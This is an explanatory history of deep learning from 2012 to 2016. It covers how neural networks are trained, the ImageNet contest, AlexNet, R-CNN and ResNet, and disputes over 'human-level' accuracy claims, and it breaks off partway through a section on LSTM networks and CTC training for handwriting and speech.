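# Deep learning from 2012 to 2016 and how its researchers understood their own work

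## What was deep learning, and where did it stand before 2012?

Deep learning is a method of building computer programs by training neural networks on examples. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Between about 2012 and 2016, deep learning became the leading method for recognizing images, speech and handwriting. Most of the people who built these systems did not think they were making progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work a person can. Many later changed their minds. To judge what they said, a reader needs to know what the systems computed and how poorly regarded neural networks had been only a few years earlier.

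### How a neural network learns

Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights are the strengths of the connections, and training adjusts them. Units in the first layer receive raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and units in later layers receive the outputs of the layer below. "Deep" means only that the network has many layers. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* noted that artificial networks do not mimic precisely how real neurons work.

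By 2015 the most popular function for a unit was the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can.

Training uses a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose a unit has one input and one weight, and its sum is positive, so the activation function leaves it unchanged. If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the output is 1, but the right answer is 2. A common loss is half the square of the error, here ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For this loss it equals the error times the input, (1 − 2) × 2 = −2. It is negative, so increasing the weight slightly would reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new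 weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, which raises the output to 1.4 and reduces the loss to 0.18.

A weight deep inside a network is harder to adjust, because its effect on the output passes through every layer above it. Backpropagation finds the gradient for such a weight by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output downward. Suppose the input of 2 in the example came from a lower unit, which had multiplied an input of 4 by its own weight of 0.5. The rate at which the loss changes with the lower unit's output is the error times the upper weight before its update, or −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Multiplying this by the lower unit's input of 4 gives −2, the gradient for the lower weight. Where a unit feeds several units above it, the algorithm adds their contributions. One pass down the network gives the gradient for every weight.

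In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three leading developers of deep learning, wrote that several groups discovered this procedure independently during the 1970s and 1980s. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. In practice, researchers use stochastic gradient descent, in which they compute the average gradient over a few examples, adjust all the weights, and repeat with a few more examples until the loss stops falling.

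This process produces a set of features, the properties by which a network describes its input. LeCun and colleagues gave the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may look nearly identical. A useful description has to ignore the pose and keep the small differences between the animals. In a trained image network, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects. No engineer specifies these features, which LeCun and colleagues considered the central point of the method.

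### Labeled data, benchmarks and graphics processors

The example above is supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. For photographs, the answer is a label such as "dog", usually supplied by a person. Researchers then test the network on examples it was not trained on, called the test set, because a network with millions of weights can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones. They call that failure overfitting.

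A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that competing groups share, which makes their claims easy to compare. MNIST supplied 60,000 labeled images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide, and was for years a standard test for new methods. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues observed in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) that there is dispute over how far a good score carries over to data from outside the benchmark.

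Training also takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, nearly all of it of the same kind. To compute a layer, a program multiplies a table of weights by a list of inputs, and it can calculate each unit's result independently of the others in the layer. A central processor does these calculations largely in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has hundreds of small execution units that can compute different parts of a layer at the same time, just as they draw different parts of the screen in a video game. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for calculations other than graphics.

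In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022), Jeffrey Dean, who led research at Google, cited a nearly twenty-fold speed-up from running one neural network algorithm on a GPU in 2004. He also cited a later experiment by Rajat Raina and colleagues, in which a GPU ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times faster than the best version for a central processor. Dean recalled that when he wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990, he was convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let neural networks solve more interesting problems. He now estimates that they needed about a million times more computing power.

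### A method out of favor

Around 2008, a typical vision system had two parts. Engineers wrote a program that converted an image into features, such as a tally of the edge directions in each small patch. SIFT and HOG were the best-known methods for this. A general-purpose classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM), then learned to sort images by those features. An SVM finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes of examples. In a chronology of object recognition, LeCun (2013) dated this combination of features and classifier to 2005 and 2006, and the purely supervised neural network to 2012.

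Yann LeCun had developed the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Slides from a talk he gave in March 2009 preserve a view of the contest from the time. LeCun (2009), in *Learning Hierarchies of Invariant Visual Features*, compared his networks with SVMs on several benchmarks. Converted to error rates, his figures were:

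| Benchmark | Convolutional network | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (photographs, 101 categories) | 74.0% | 33.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.62% | 1.40% |
| Small NORB (photographs of toys, 5 categories) | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| Big NORB (larger version of the toy set) | 7.8% | 43.3% |

LeCun was an advocate for his networks and chose the comparisons, but he printed the worst one with the comment "OUCH!" He attributed this result to Caltech-101 having only 30 training images per category, too few to set so many weights. His networks won where labels were plentiful, but the photographs most vision researchers cared about came in small labeled sets, and for those the SVM was the sensible choice.

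Even the scarcity of labels was an incomplete explanation, and LeCun seems to have suspected this, since he added "or so we thought" when he gave it. His group had learned 96 small image filters from unlabeled pictures and put an SVM on top of them. This system recognized 16% of the images in Caltech-101. Rectification, which here meant discarding the sign of each filter's output and keeping its size, raised the figure to 51%. Adjusting for local contrast raised it to 58%, compared with 59% for a similar system with hand-designed filters. Some of the weakness people attributed to learned features therefore came from a minor detail of the calculation.

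The objections from theory were more general. Training an SVM is a convex problem, which means that the loss has a single valley and a method that keeps going downhill must reach the bottom. The loss of a neural network has a more complicated shape, and many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small change increases the loss. They also expected a model with so many weights to overfit. Leech and colleagues call the argument about overfitting a misapplication of statistical learning theory. As for local minima, LeCun and colleagues reported in 2015 that large networks reach solutions of very similar quality wherever they start. In 2008 nobody could prove this, and LeCun's side relied on his experience that the networks worked when he trained them.

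Other researchers often could not get neural networks to work. A computer vision researcher interviewed by the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières for *Neurons Spike Back* (2018) said that only five laboratories in the world knew how. The researcher said that until 2010 neural networks were "a has-been field" in which one could not publish a paper, and remembered colleagues avoiding lunch with LeCun when he visited. In 2007, after NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, refused their papers, the neural network researchers held a side meeting at a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" The journalist Timothy B. Lee was a computer science student at Princeton in the fall of 2008. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, he recalled that a lecture and a textbook had given him the impression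 that the subject was a "backwater".

These memories were recorded after deep learning had succeeded, when a story of exile followed by triumph was pleasant to tell. The interviewee also spoke loosely, describing the graduate student Alex Krizhevsky as "like 17" when he presented his prize-winning image network in 2012. Neural networks also had some success before 2012. Banks had used LeCun's networks to read checks since 1996, and Cardon and colleagues found that from the mid-1990s academic work on neural networks drew more citations than work on symbolic AI, the older approach of programming explicit rules and logic. But their search terms would have included work by engineers in any science who used a small network as a tool, and their comparison leaves out SVMs. The finding therefore does not refute the recollections of people in machine learning and vision, though it does limit them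 to those fields.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Lugano, Switzerland, protested more sharply. The *Nature* review had said that mainstream vision and machine-learning researchers largely abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. Schmidhuber's reply, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, called this misleading. In 2011 convolutional networks trained on GPUs had won a traffic-sign recognition contest in Silicon Valley, with half the error rate of human participants and a third that of the nearest competing program. Schmidhuber had a stake in who got credit, but the result stands, and it came a year before the one usually called the turning point. Most vision researchers, however, did not change their methods because of it. Traffic signs are uniform, so success on them did not show whether a network could handle ordinary photographs.

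The low opinion of deep learning matched its scores on small sets of photographs, but it went too far as a verdict on the idea itself. LeCun's own table showed the ranking reversing as the number of labels grew. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist whose argument Leech and colleagues take up, attributes much of the long stagnation to unsuitable hardware, because an idea can lose out for decades when the available computers run it badly. In 2008, few people could tell whether an idea was bad or just lacked data and processors.

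### The revival of 2006

A small group of researchers around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, supported by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, had meanwhile been working on the shortage of labeled data. From about 2006 they trained networks one layer at a time on unlabeled data. In LeCun's version, an encoder turned the image into a set of features, a decoder tried to rebuild the image from them, and training reduced the difference between the two images. To stop the encoder from copying its input, the researchers allowed only a few features to be active at once. They then froze the first layer, used its features as the input to a second, and repeated this for each further layer. Finally, they added an output layer and adjusted the whole network by backpropagation on whatever labeled examples they had.

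This pretraining gave the weights a sensible starting point. It worked well for recognizing handwritten digits and detecting pedestrians, especially when few labeled examples were available, and from 2009 it produced record results in speech recognition. It also gave the group a name for its work, "deep learning", a term that Cardon and colleagues credit to Hinton in 2006.

Unsupervised pretraining turned out to be a temporary aid. With large labeled datasets and rectified units, researchers could train deep networks from random starting weights, and LeCun and colleagues concluded that only small datasets had needed the pretraining stage. The revival's lasting effect was to persuade more people that deep networks could be trained.

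### Narrow systems and AGI

Every system described so far was trained for one task and could do no other. A network that read the amounts on checks could not transcribe speech, so a group that wanted transcription had to collect recordings and train another network. But the learning procedure was general, and backpropagation could train networks to recognize digits, toys or speech. Much of the later disagreement was about whether the narrowness of the systems or the generality of the procedure mattered more.

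Artificial intelligence began with the ambition to build a general machine. The 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field set out to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who by 1991 saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and wrote that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence.

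The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) arose partly in response to that retreat. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge, but few people noticed. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a collection of essays. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the collection as *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. When neural networks took over image recognition, the term was still new and used mainly by a small community outside mainstream machine learning.

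The term AGI has never had a settled meaning. Gubrud required that the machine be usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A machine might meet an economic definition but not one that requires every human intellectual ability, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

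### Dating the period

People apply the label "golden age" to these years in retrospect, and it has no settled origin or boundaries. Dean used a similar phrase, "golden decade", first in a lecture, Dean (2021), *A Golden Decade of Advances in Computing Driven by Deep Learning*, and then in his 2022 essay. His decade runs from around 2011 to 2021, ending there because that is when he was writing. An article at The Next Web placed the golden age in the future, using the phrase "on the cusp of the golden age of AI".

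Historians divide the history of deep learning into different periods. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, use three waves taken from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville: cybernetics from the 1940s to the 1960s, connectionism in the 1980s and 1990s, and deep learning from about 2006. The 2006 date marks the invention of pretraining. Communications of the ACM's *What Led Computer Vision to Deep Learning?* also counts three waves, but considers the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the network that won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest, most responsible for the third. Leech and colleagues describe a "liftoff" from 2010 to 2016, followed by a "large scale era". They place the break at 2016 based on a quantitative study, the game-playing systems that began with AlphaGo, and the success after 2017 of very large networks of a type called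 the Transformer.

A history of what researchers believed is better started in 2012 than in 2006 or 2010, because earlier successes had convinced specialists, while AlexNet quickly changed the methods of a whole neighboring field. The year 2016 is a good place to end. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* ranks AlphaGo's victory at Go that year among the most influential demonstrations of deep learning's superiority over symbolic AI, and Leech and colleagues date a great influx of researchers and capital to about the same time. That year also falls just before the Transformer and the general-purpose language models that followed. These models learn to predict text and can then do many tasks without separate training for each, and no one who gave an opinion about general intelligence between 2012 and 2016 had seen one.

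## How did neural networks take over image recognition?

The traffic-sign contest of 2011 had changed few minds in computer vision. Jitendra Malik, a skeptical computer vision researcher at Berkeley, recalled in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that he had told Hinton the field would need to see results on the real-world datasets it used. The dataset that made such a result possible came from a group with no particular interest in neural networks.

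### ImageNet and its contest

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She had built Caltech-101, the set of about 9,000 photographs on which LeCun's network did badly, and had noticed that recognition programs improved when they learned from more images and more varied ones. Most of her colleagues worked on algorithms and paid little attention to data. According to Understanding AI, which draws on Li's memoir, a mentor told her a few months in that she had "taken this idea way too far".

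Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "German shepherd" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". Her group searched the web for pictures of each noun, in several languages, and then needed people to remove the wrong ones. In *Where have we been?*, a 2017 talk, Li and Deng showed the calculation that nearly ended the project. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three people checking every image and two checks per second, the work would take one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. There were too few Princeton undergraduates to do it, so the group turned to Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, some 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the images.

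Each worker read a definition, looked at a batch of candidate images and marked the ones that contained the object. People disagree more often about which images show a Burmese cat than about which show a cat, so the group required more votes for some categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that a hand check of 1,500 test images found only five mistakes. By then ImageNet held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. It had attracted little notice when it appeared in 2009, and Li set up a yearly contest partly to get people to use it.

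The contest used 1,000 of the categories. From 2012 on, each team received about 1.28 million labeled images for training and 50,000 for checking its progress. The organizers kept the labels of another 100,000 images secret and scored the teams on those. About 120 categories were dog breeds. The organizers had replaced 90 categories with breeds in 2012 to test whether programs could make fine distinctions.

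The main score was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. Programs were allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several objects. With a single guess, a program could be marked wrong for correctly naming an apple in a picture that also contained a strawberry and was labeled "strawberry." The organizers also tried top-1 error, which counts only the best guess, and found that it ranked the teams in the same order.

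The first two winners used the standard method of the time, hand-designed features followed by support vector machines. Their top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Li later wrote that after the second contest she began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

### How AlexNet worked

At the University of Toronto, Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and he saw ImageNet as the chance to show it. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a Computer History Museum account that Hinton reviewed, Sutskever persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to try. Krizhevsky had already written fast GPU code for convolutional networks and used it on a set of tiny pictures. He extended the code and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

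*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network that people later called AlexNet. The network has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below.

Convolution reduces the number of weights a network needs. AlexNet's input is a 224 × 224 pixel color image with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A unit connected to all of them would need as many weights. A unit in AlexNet's first layer is connected only to an 11 × 11 pixel patch, so it needs 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, which together are called a filter. The program lays the filter over a patch, multiplies each number by the weight on top of it and adds up the products.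 Then it moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this with the same weights. The result is a map of how strongly each part of the image matches the filter's pattern, which might be an edge at a certain angle or a blob of a certain color.

The first layer has 96 filters with 363 weights each, for a total of 34,848, fewer than a quarter of what a single unit connected to the whole image would need. Applying the filters at 55 × 55 positions produces 290,400 outputs. If a separate unit computed each output from the whole image, the layer would need about 43.7 billion weights. Limiting each unit to its own patch reduces that to about 105 million, and sharing the weights across positions reduces it to 34,848.

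Sharing weights across an image works because a pattern worth detecting in one corner is usually worth detecting in another. Krizhevsky and colleagues described this as a strong and mostly correct assumption about images. They needed it because even ImageNet had too few examples to teach a network everything. Although engineers no longer designed the features, they still built some knowledge about images into the network.

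The later convolutional layers do the same thing with the maps from the layer below. After three of the convolutional layers, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window of a map, three positions wide. This shrinks the maps and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per category, which the program converts into probabilities that add up to 1. Training raises the probability of the right category.

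AlexNet had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998. Lecture slides from NYU describe AlexNet as the same model as the earlier one, but with more layers, more data, a GPU program that ran 50 times faster and better protection against overfitting.

Rectified units helped networks train faster. Older networks used functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope is nearly zero for large sums. Backpropagation multiplies by that slope, so the weights below hardly change. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for every positive sum. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with hyperbolic tangent units.

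Memory was the other limit. A graphics card of the time held 3 gigabytes, too little for the network Krizhevsky wanted, so he split the filters evenly between two cards that exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times. In every run, without being programmed to, the filters on one card came to respond mainly to edges regardless of color, and those on the other mainly to color.

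The network had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training images, so overfitting was the main danger. "It overfits a lot," the team wrote in its slides (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). One remedy was data augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training images that keep their labels. The team stored each image at 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224 by 224 pieces of it, half of them mirrored. With 32 possible shifts across, 32 down and two orientations, each image had 2,048 versions. These were nearly identical, so they helped far less than 2,048 times as much new data would have, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. The team also varied the color and brightness of the images at random, since a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is.

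The second remedy was dropout. Whenever the program processed a training image, it switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half. A unit could then not depend on particular other units, so it had to learn a feature that was useful in many combinations. During testing, the program used all the units and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

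The team did not use the unsupervised pretraining that had revived the field in 2006, although it expected that pretraining would have helped.

### The result of 2012

AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo that used hand-designed features. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet. In their history of the contest, Russakovsky and colleagues instead use 16.4%, the error of five networks that trained only on the contest's own images. The averaging and extra data did not decide the contest, since one network alone had an error of 18.2%, still 8 points lower than that of the runner-up, which had also combined several classifiers. In an analysis by ImageNet, AlexNet beat the Tokyo entry on nearly all categories.

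AlexNet made about 41 percent fewer errors than the second-place team, with an accuracy of 84.7% against 73.8%. Later accounts sometimes misstate this margin. Li and Krishna (2022), for example, wrote in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that AlexNet's accuracy was 41 percent higher.

The paper measured what several of its design choices contributed, in percentage points of error:

| Design choice | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
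|---|---|---|
| Keeping any one of the middle layers | about 2 | not given |
| Twice as many convolutional filters, on two GPUs | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the predictions for ten pieces of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Scaling down a unit's output when neighboring filters respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random color changes in training | more than 1 | not given |
| Overlapping windows in max pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

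The first row is the evidence that depth mattered. Removing a convolutional layer makes the network perform worse, even though the layer contains only about 1% of the network's weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that "the depth really is important for achieving our results". The test supports them, but the 2-point difference is a small part of the lead over hand-designed features. They gave no figures for dropout or for the random pieces, saying only that the network overfits badly without them, and they did not test the network with fewer training images. A reader in 2012 could see that the combination worked, but not how much of its success came from the network and how much from ImageNet.

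### Florence, October 2012

The organizers sent the contestants preliminary results on October 8 and held a workshop on October 12 at the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence, according to ImageNet's contest page (2012). Li had meant to stay at home with her baby but changed her mind when she saw the scores. She wrote later that most people in the field regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Krizhevsky's talk was last on ImageNet's agenda, from 5:05 to 5:30 p.m., followed by half an hour of discussion.

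No transcript of that discussion seems to have survived, so accounts of the reactions rely on memory. Malik, who was there, remembered that everyone found the results impressive and that people then argued about how general they were. They asked whether the method would also work for object detection, in which a program must find and outline every object in a picture, and whether other groups could reproduce the result or it depended on Krizhevsky's skill. They also asked what guaranteed that gradient descent would find a good minimum, since it is only sure of finding a local one. Hsu writes more bluntly that veteran vision researchers "weren't convinced".

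The journalist Cade Metz, whom Understanding AI quotes, reports that LeCun stood up after the talk and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Metz's book appeared about a decade later, and LeCun had reason to be pleased, since the winning network was a larger version of his own. Hsu, who lists Metz's book among his sources, writes that LeCun called it a turning point "for AI", but the remark Metz reports is only about computer vision. Ten days after the workshop, Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford graduate student who worked on vision, published an essay on how "really, really far away" AI still was.

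The doubters also had a different idea of what research was for. In a prologue to a reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun because it used neural networks and "therefore provided no insight into how to design a vision system". They told this story as winners, to show how wrong the reviewers were. But a reviewer who wanted to understand vision had some reason to be dissatisfied with 60 million weights that nobody could interpret. AlexNet's score left that complaint unanswered but made it matter less to people who wanted programs that worked.

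### What persuaded the doubters

Other teams showed within a year that they could do it too. In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, more than in the three previous years combined. Most used convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. The 2013 winner, the start-up Clarifai, reduced the top-5 error to 11.7%. Companies moved even faster. Within months of the 2012 contest, Google paid $44 million for the firm that Hinton and his two students had set up.

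Success on one dataset might still have been peculiar to that dataset. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University, tested this. They took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its features and retrained only the final classifier on other collections of photographs, a method researchers call transfer learning. The network beat the best published results on Caltech-101 and its larger successor, Caltech-256. Caltech-101 had been LeCun's worst benchmark in 2009, when he blamed the shortage of labeled images. Zeiler and Fergus needed the few images in each category only to train the classifier, because the network had already learned its features from ImageNet.

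Object detection was a harder test, and the one Malik cared about. In November 2013 Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Malik, all at Berkeley, presented R-CNN. An existing program first proposed about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. R-CNN stretched or squeezed each region to a fixed size, ran it through a network like AlexNet to get its features, and used a support vector machine for each category to classify it. The group trained the network first on ImageNet's image labels and then on the much smaller number of pictures in which people had drawn boxes around the objects, a step called fine-tuning.

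The usual score for detection is average precision, which rises when a program finds more of the objects and falls when it raises false alarms. Russakovsky and colleagues report that R-CNN scored 31.4% on the contest's detection task, where the 2013 winner had scored 22.6%. R-CNN used extra images from the classification task, but they probably explain only a small part of the difference, because another team's system gained only 1.3 points when it added them. The 2014 winner, also a convolutional network, reached 43.9%.

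Malik regards R-CNN as one of the results that settled the matter. He has a stake in that view as a co-author, but his account is more credible because he had been a skeptic and had named the test before his own group ran it. R-CNN was also a compromise with conventional computer vision. It kept that field's region proposals and support vector machines, so a vision researcher could adopt the network's features without giving up everything else. The 2013 detection winner made a different compromise, using hand-designed features and a convolutional network that only adjusted the scores.

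The worry about local minima never got a comparable answer. Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing proof that gradient descent would find good solutions. Students and company engineers had learned to make it work in many settings anyway, and he was content to leave the explanation to theorists.

Transfer also had limits. Li and Krishna say that almost every vision method now starts from a network trained on ImageNet, with medical imaging a prominent exception. ImageNet has no labeled tumors, and online crowd workers cannot supply them. The pretrained network provided visual features, but each new task still needed some examples and training of its own.

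### Deeper networks and the skip connection

The contest's categories did not change after 2012, so error rates from 2012 onward are directly comparable. The 2010 and 2011 rates are roughly comparable, since the number of categories was the same.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | hand-designed features, SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed features, SVM | 25.8% |
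| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | convolutional networks, 8 layers | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | several convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | convolutional networks, 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | convolutional networks, up to 152 layers | 3.6% |

All of these winners trained only on the images the contest provided. An Oxford team came second in 2014 with networks of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%. More layers seemed to mean fewer errors, so an obvious next step was to keep adding layers.

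Adding layers stopped improving accuracy at a few dozen layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, from December 2015, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun of Microsoft Research compared an ordinary network of 18 layers with one of 34. The deeper one did worse, with a top-1 error of 28.5% against 27.9%. Overfitting could not be the reason, because the deeper network also had a higher error on its training images. In principle, the deeper network could match the shallower one if its extra layers passed their input along unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find this solution or one as good.

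Their remedy was the skip connection. In an ordinary network, a block of two or three layers has to turn an input x into the desired output. In ResNet, a connection carries x around the block and adds it to the block's own result, F(x), so the output is F(x) + x. Suppose the input is 3 and the best output would be 3.1. An ordinary block has to learn to turn 3 into 3.1, but a ResNet block has to learn only the difference, 0.1. If a block has nothing useful to add, training can push its weights toward zero so that the input passes through unchanged, which makes extra layers nearly harmless.

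Skip connections reversed the order. The 34-layer network now had a top-1 error of 25.0%, while the 18-layer network had 27.9%, about the same as without them. This was a better experiment on depth than AlexNet's because it showed both that extra layers could help and why they had previously failed to. The group went on to build a 152-layer network, and a combination of its networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, less than a quarter of the winning error in 2012.

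### What "human-level" meant

To judge a score of 6.7%, researchers needed to know how well a person would do. Karpathy described his attempt in September 2014 in "What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet". The contest's history gives the results without naming him, but Li and Deng credit them to him.

A web page showed him a test image beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and he chose five categories. He practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 at about one a minute, or about 25 hours in total. He needed only seconds for familiar objects but minutes for unfamiliar dog breeds. His top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second person, who practiced on only 100 images and labeled 258, had an error of 12.0%. In almost half of those mistakes, the person hadn't thought of the right category as an option.

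Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. Of Karpathy's errors, 37% involved fine distinctions between breeds or species, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds, but it failed on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, on photographs with color filters, and on drawings, toys and statues. Karpathy made no errors because an object was small or thin, or because it was a drawing or a toy. Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best programs.

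The prediction came true in about five months. In February 2015 the Microsoft group that later built ResNet reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), whose subtitle included the phrase "surpassing human-level performance". The human level was Karpathy's 5.1%, which he measured on 1,500 images. That sample gives a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so a lead of 0.16 points shows only that the two were about equal. ResNet's error of 3.57%, ten months later, was clearly lower than Karpathy's.

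It was lower than 5.1%, but that was one man's error rate. On 204 images that both annotators had labeled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error rate was 4.9%. That comparison favors the humans, because it allows them ten guesses instead of five. But the two annotators often missed different pictures, which suggests that a team with more practice would have done better than 5.1%. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) later compared networks with five trained labelers over a year, and reported that the field still lacked much context for what the accuracy figures meant.

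The claim also covered only a narrow task. A network matched a trained person at choosing among 1,000 labels, many of which an ordinary person has never heard of. In 2014 the best programs still had an average precision below 50% at finding all the objects in a scene, and researchers had already found that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, could make a network mislabel it. The Microsoft group acknowledged that its result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". It added that the result showed the "tremendous potential" of such programs to match people at visual recognition, but it made no claim about intelligence in general.

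## How did neural networks take over handwriting and speech recognition?

An image network like AlexNet takes a picture of fixed size and assigns it one label. A line of handwriting or a spoken sentence can have any length, its transcription is a sequence, and nobody marks where one letter or sound ends and the next begins. Networks for such data needed a memory and a different training method, and researchers had developed both well before 2012, mostly outside computer vision.

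### Recurrent networks and the LSTM cell

A recurrent neural network reads its input one step at a time. A step might be one position of a pen or a hundredth of a second of sound. At each step the network computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from the new input and the previous hidden state:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state, and W, U and b are weights. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The weights are the same at every step, so the network can process a sequence of any length. In principle, the hidden state can carry information from the first step to the last.

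In practice, ordinary recurrent networks had trouble learning to use inputs from many steps earlier. Backpropagation treats each time step as a layer, and at every step back it multiplies the gradient by a weight and by the slope of the tanh function. If that product is 0.8, then after 25 steps the gradient has shrunk to 0.8^25, or about 0.4% of its original size, and earlier inputs have almost no effect on how the weights change. In a recording of a moving pen, 25 steps may cover a single letter.

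Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) cell. The cell stores a number, c. In the version that most later systems used, three gates control it. A gate is a small unit with an output between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at each step. The cell's content changes according to

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

where g_t is the candidate for new content. The input gate, i_t, sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the forget gate, f_t, sets how much of the old content stays. An output gate sets how much of the content the rest of the network receives.

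Suppose the cell holds 0.8. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, it can hold 0.8 for hundreds of steps. If the forget gate then drops to 0.5 and the input gate opens fully to a candidate of 0.3, the new content is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. The gradient passing back through the cell shrinks at each step only by a factor of f_t, the forget gate's value. If f_t is 0.99, 78% of the gradient is left after 25 steps. Training sets the gates' weights along with all the others, so no engineer has to decide what the cell should store.

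Many systems add a second recurrent layer that runs from the end of the sequence to the beginning. The network can then interpret an unclear letter using the letters after it as well as those before it.

### Training without marking the letters

Ordinary training needs a correct label for every time step of the input, but a transcript gives only the letters in order. In 2006 Alex Graves, his doctoral adviser Schmidhuber and two colleagues published connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method for training a network without a label for each step.

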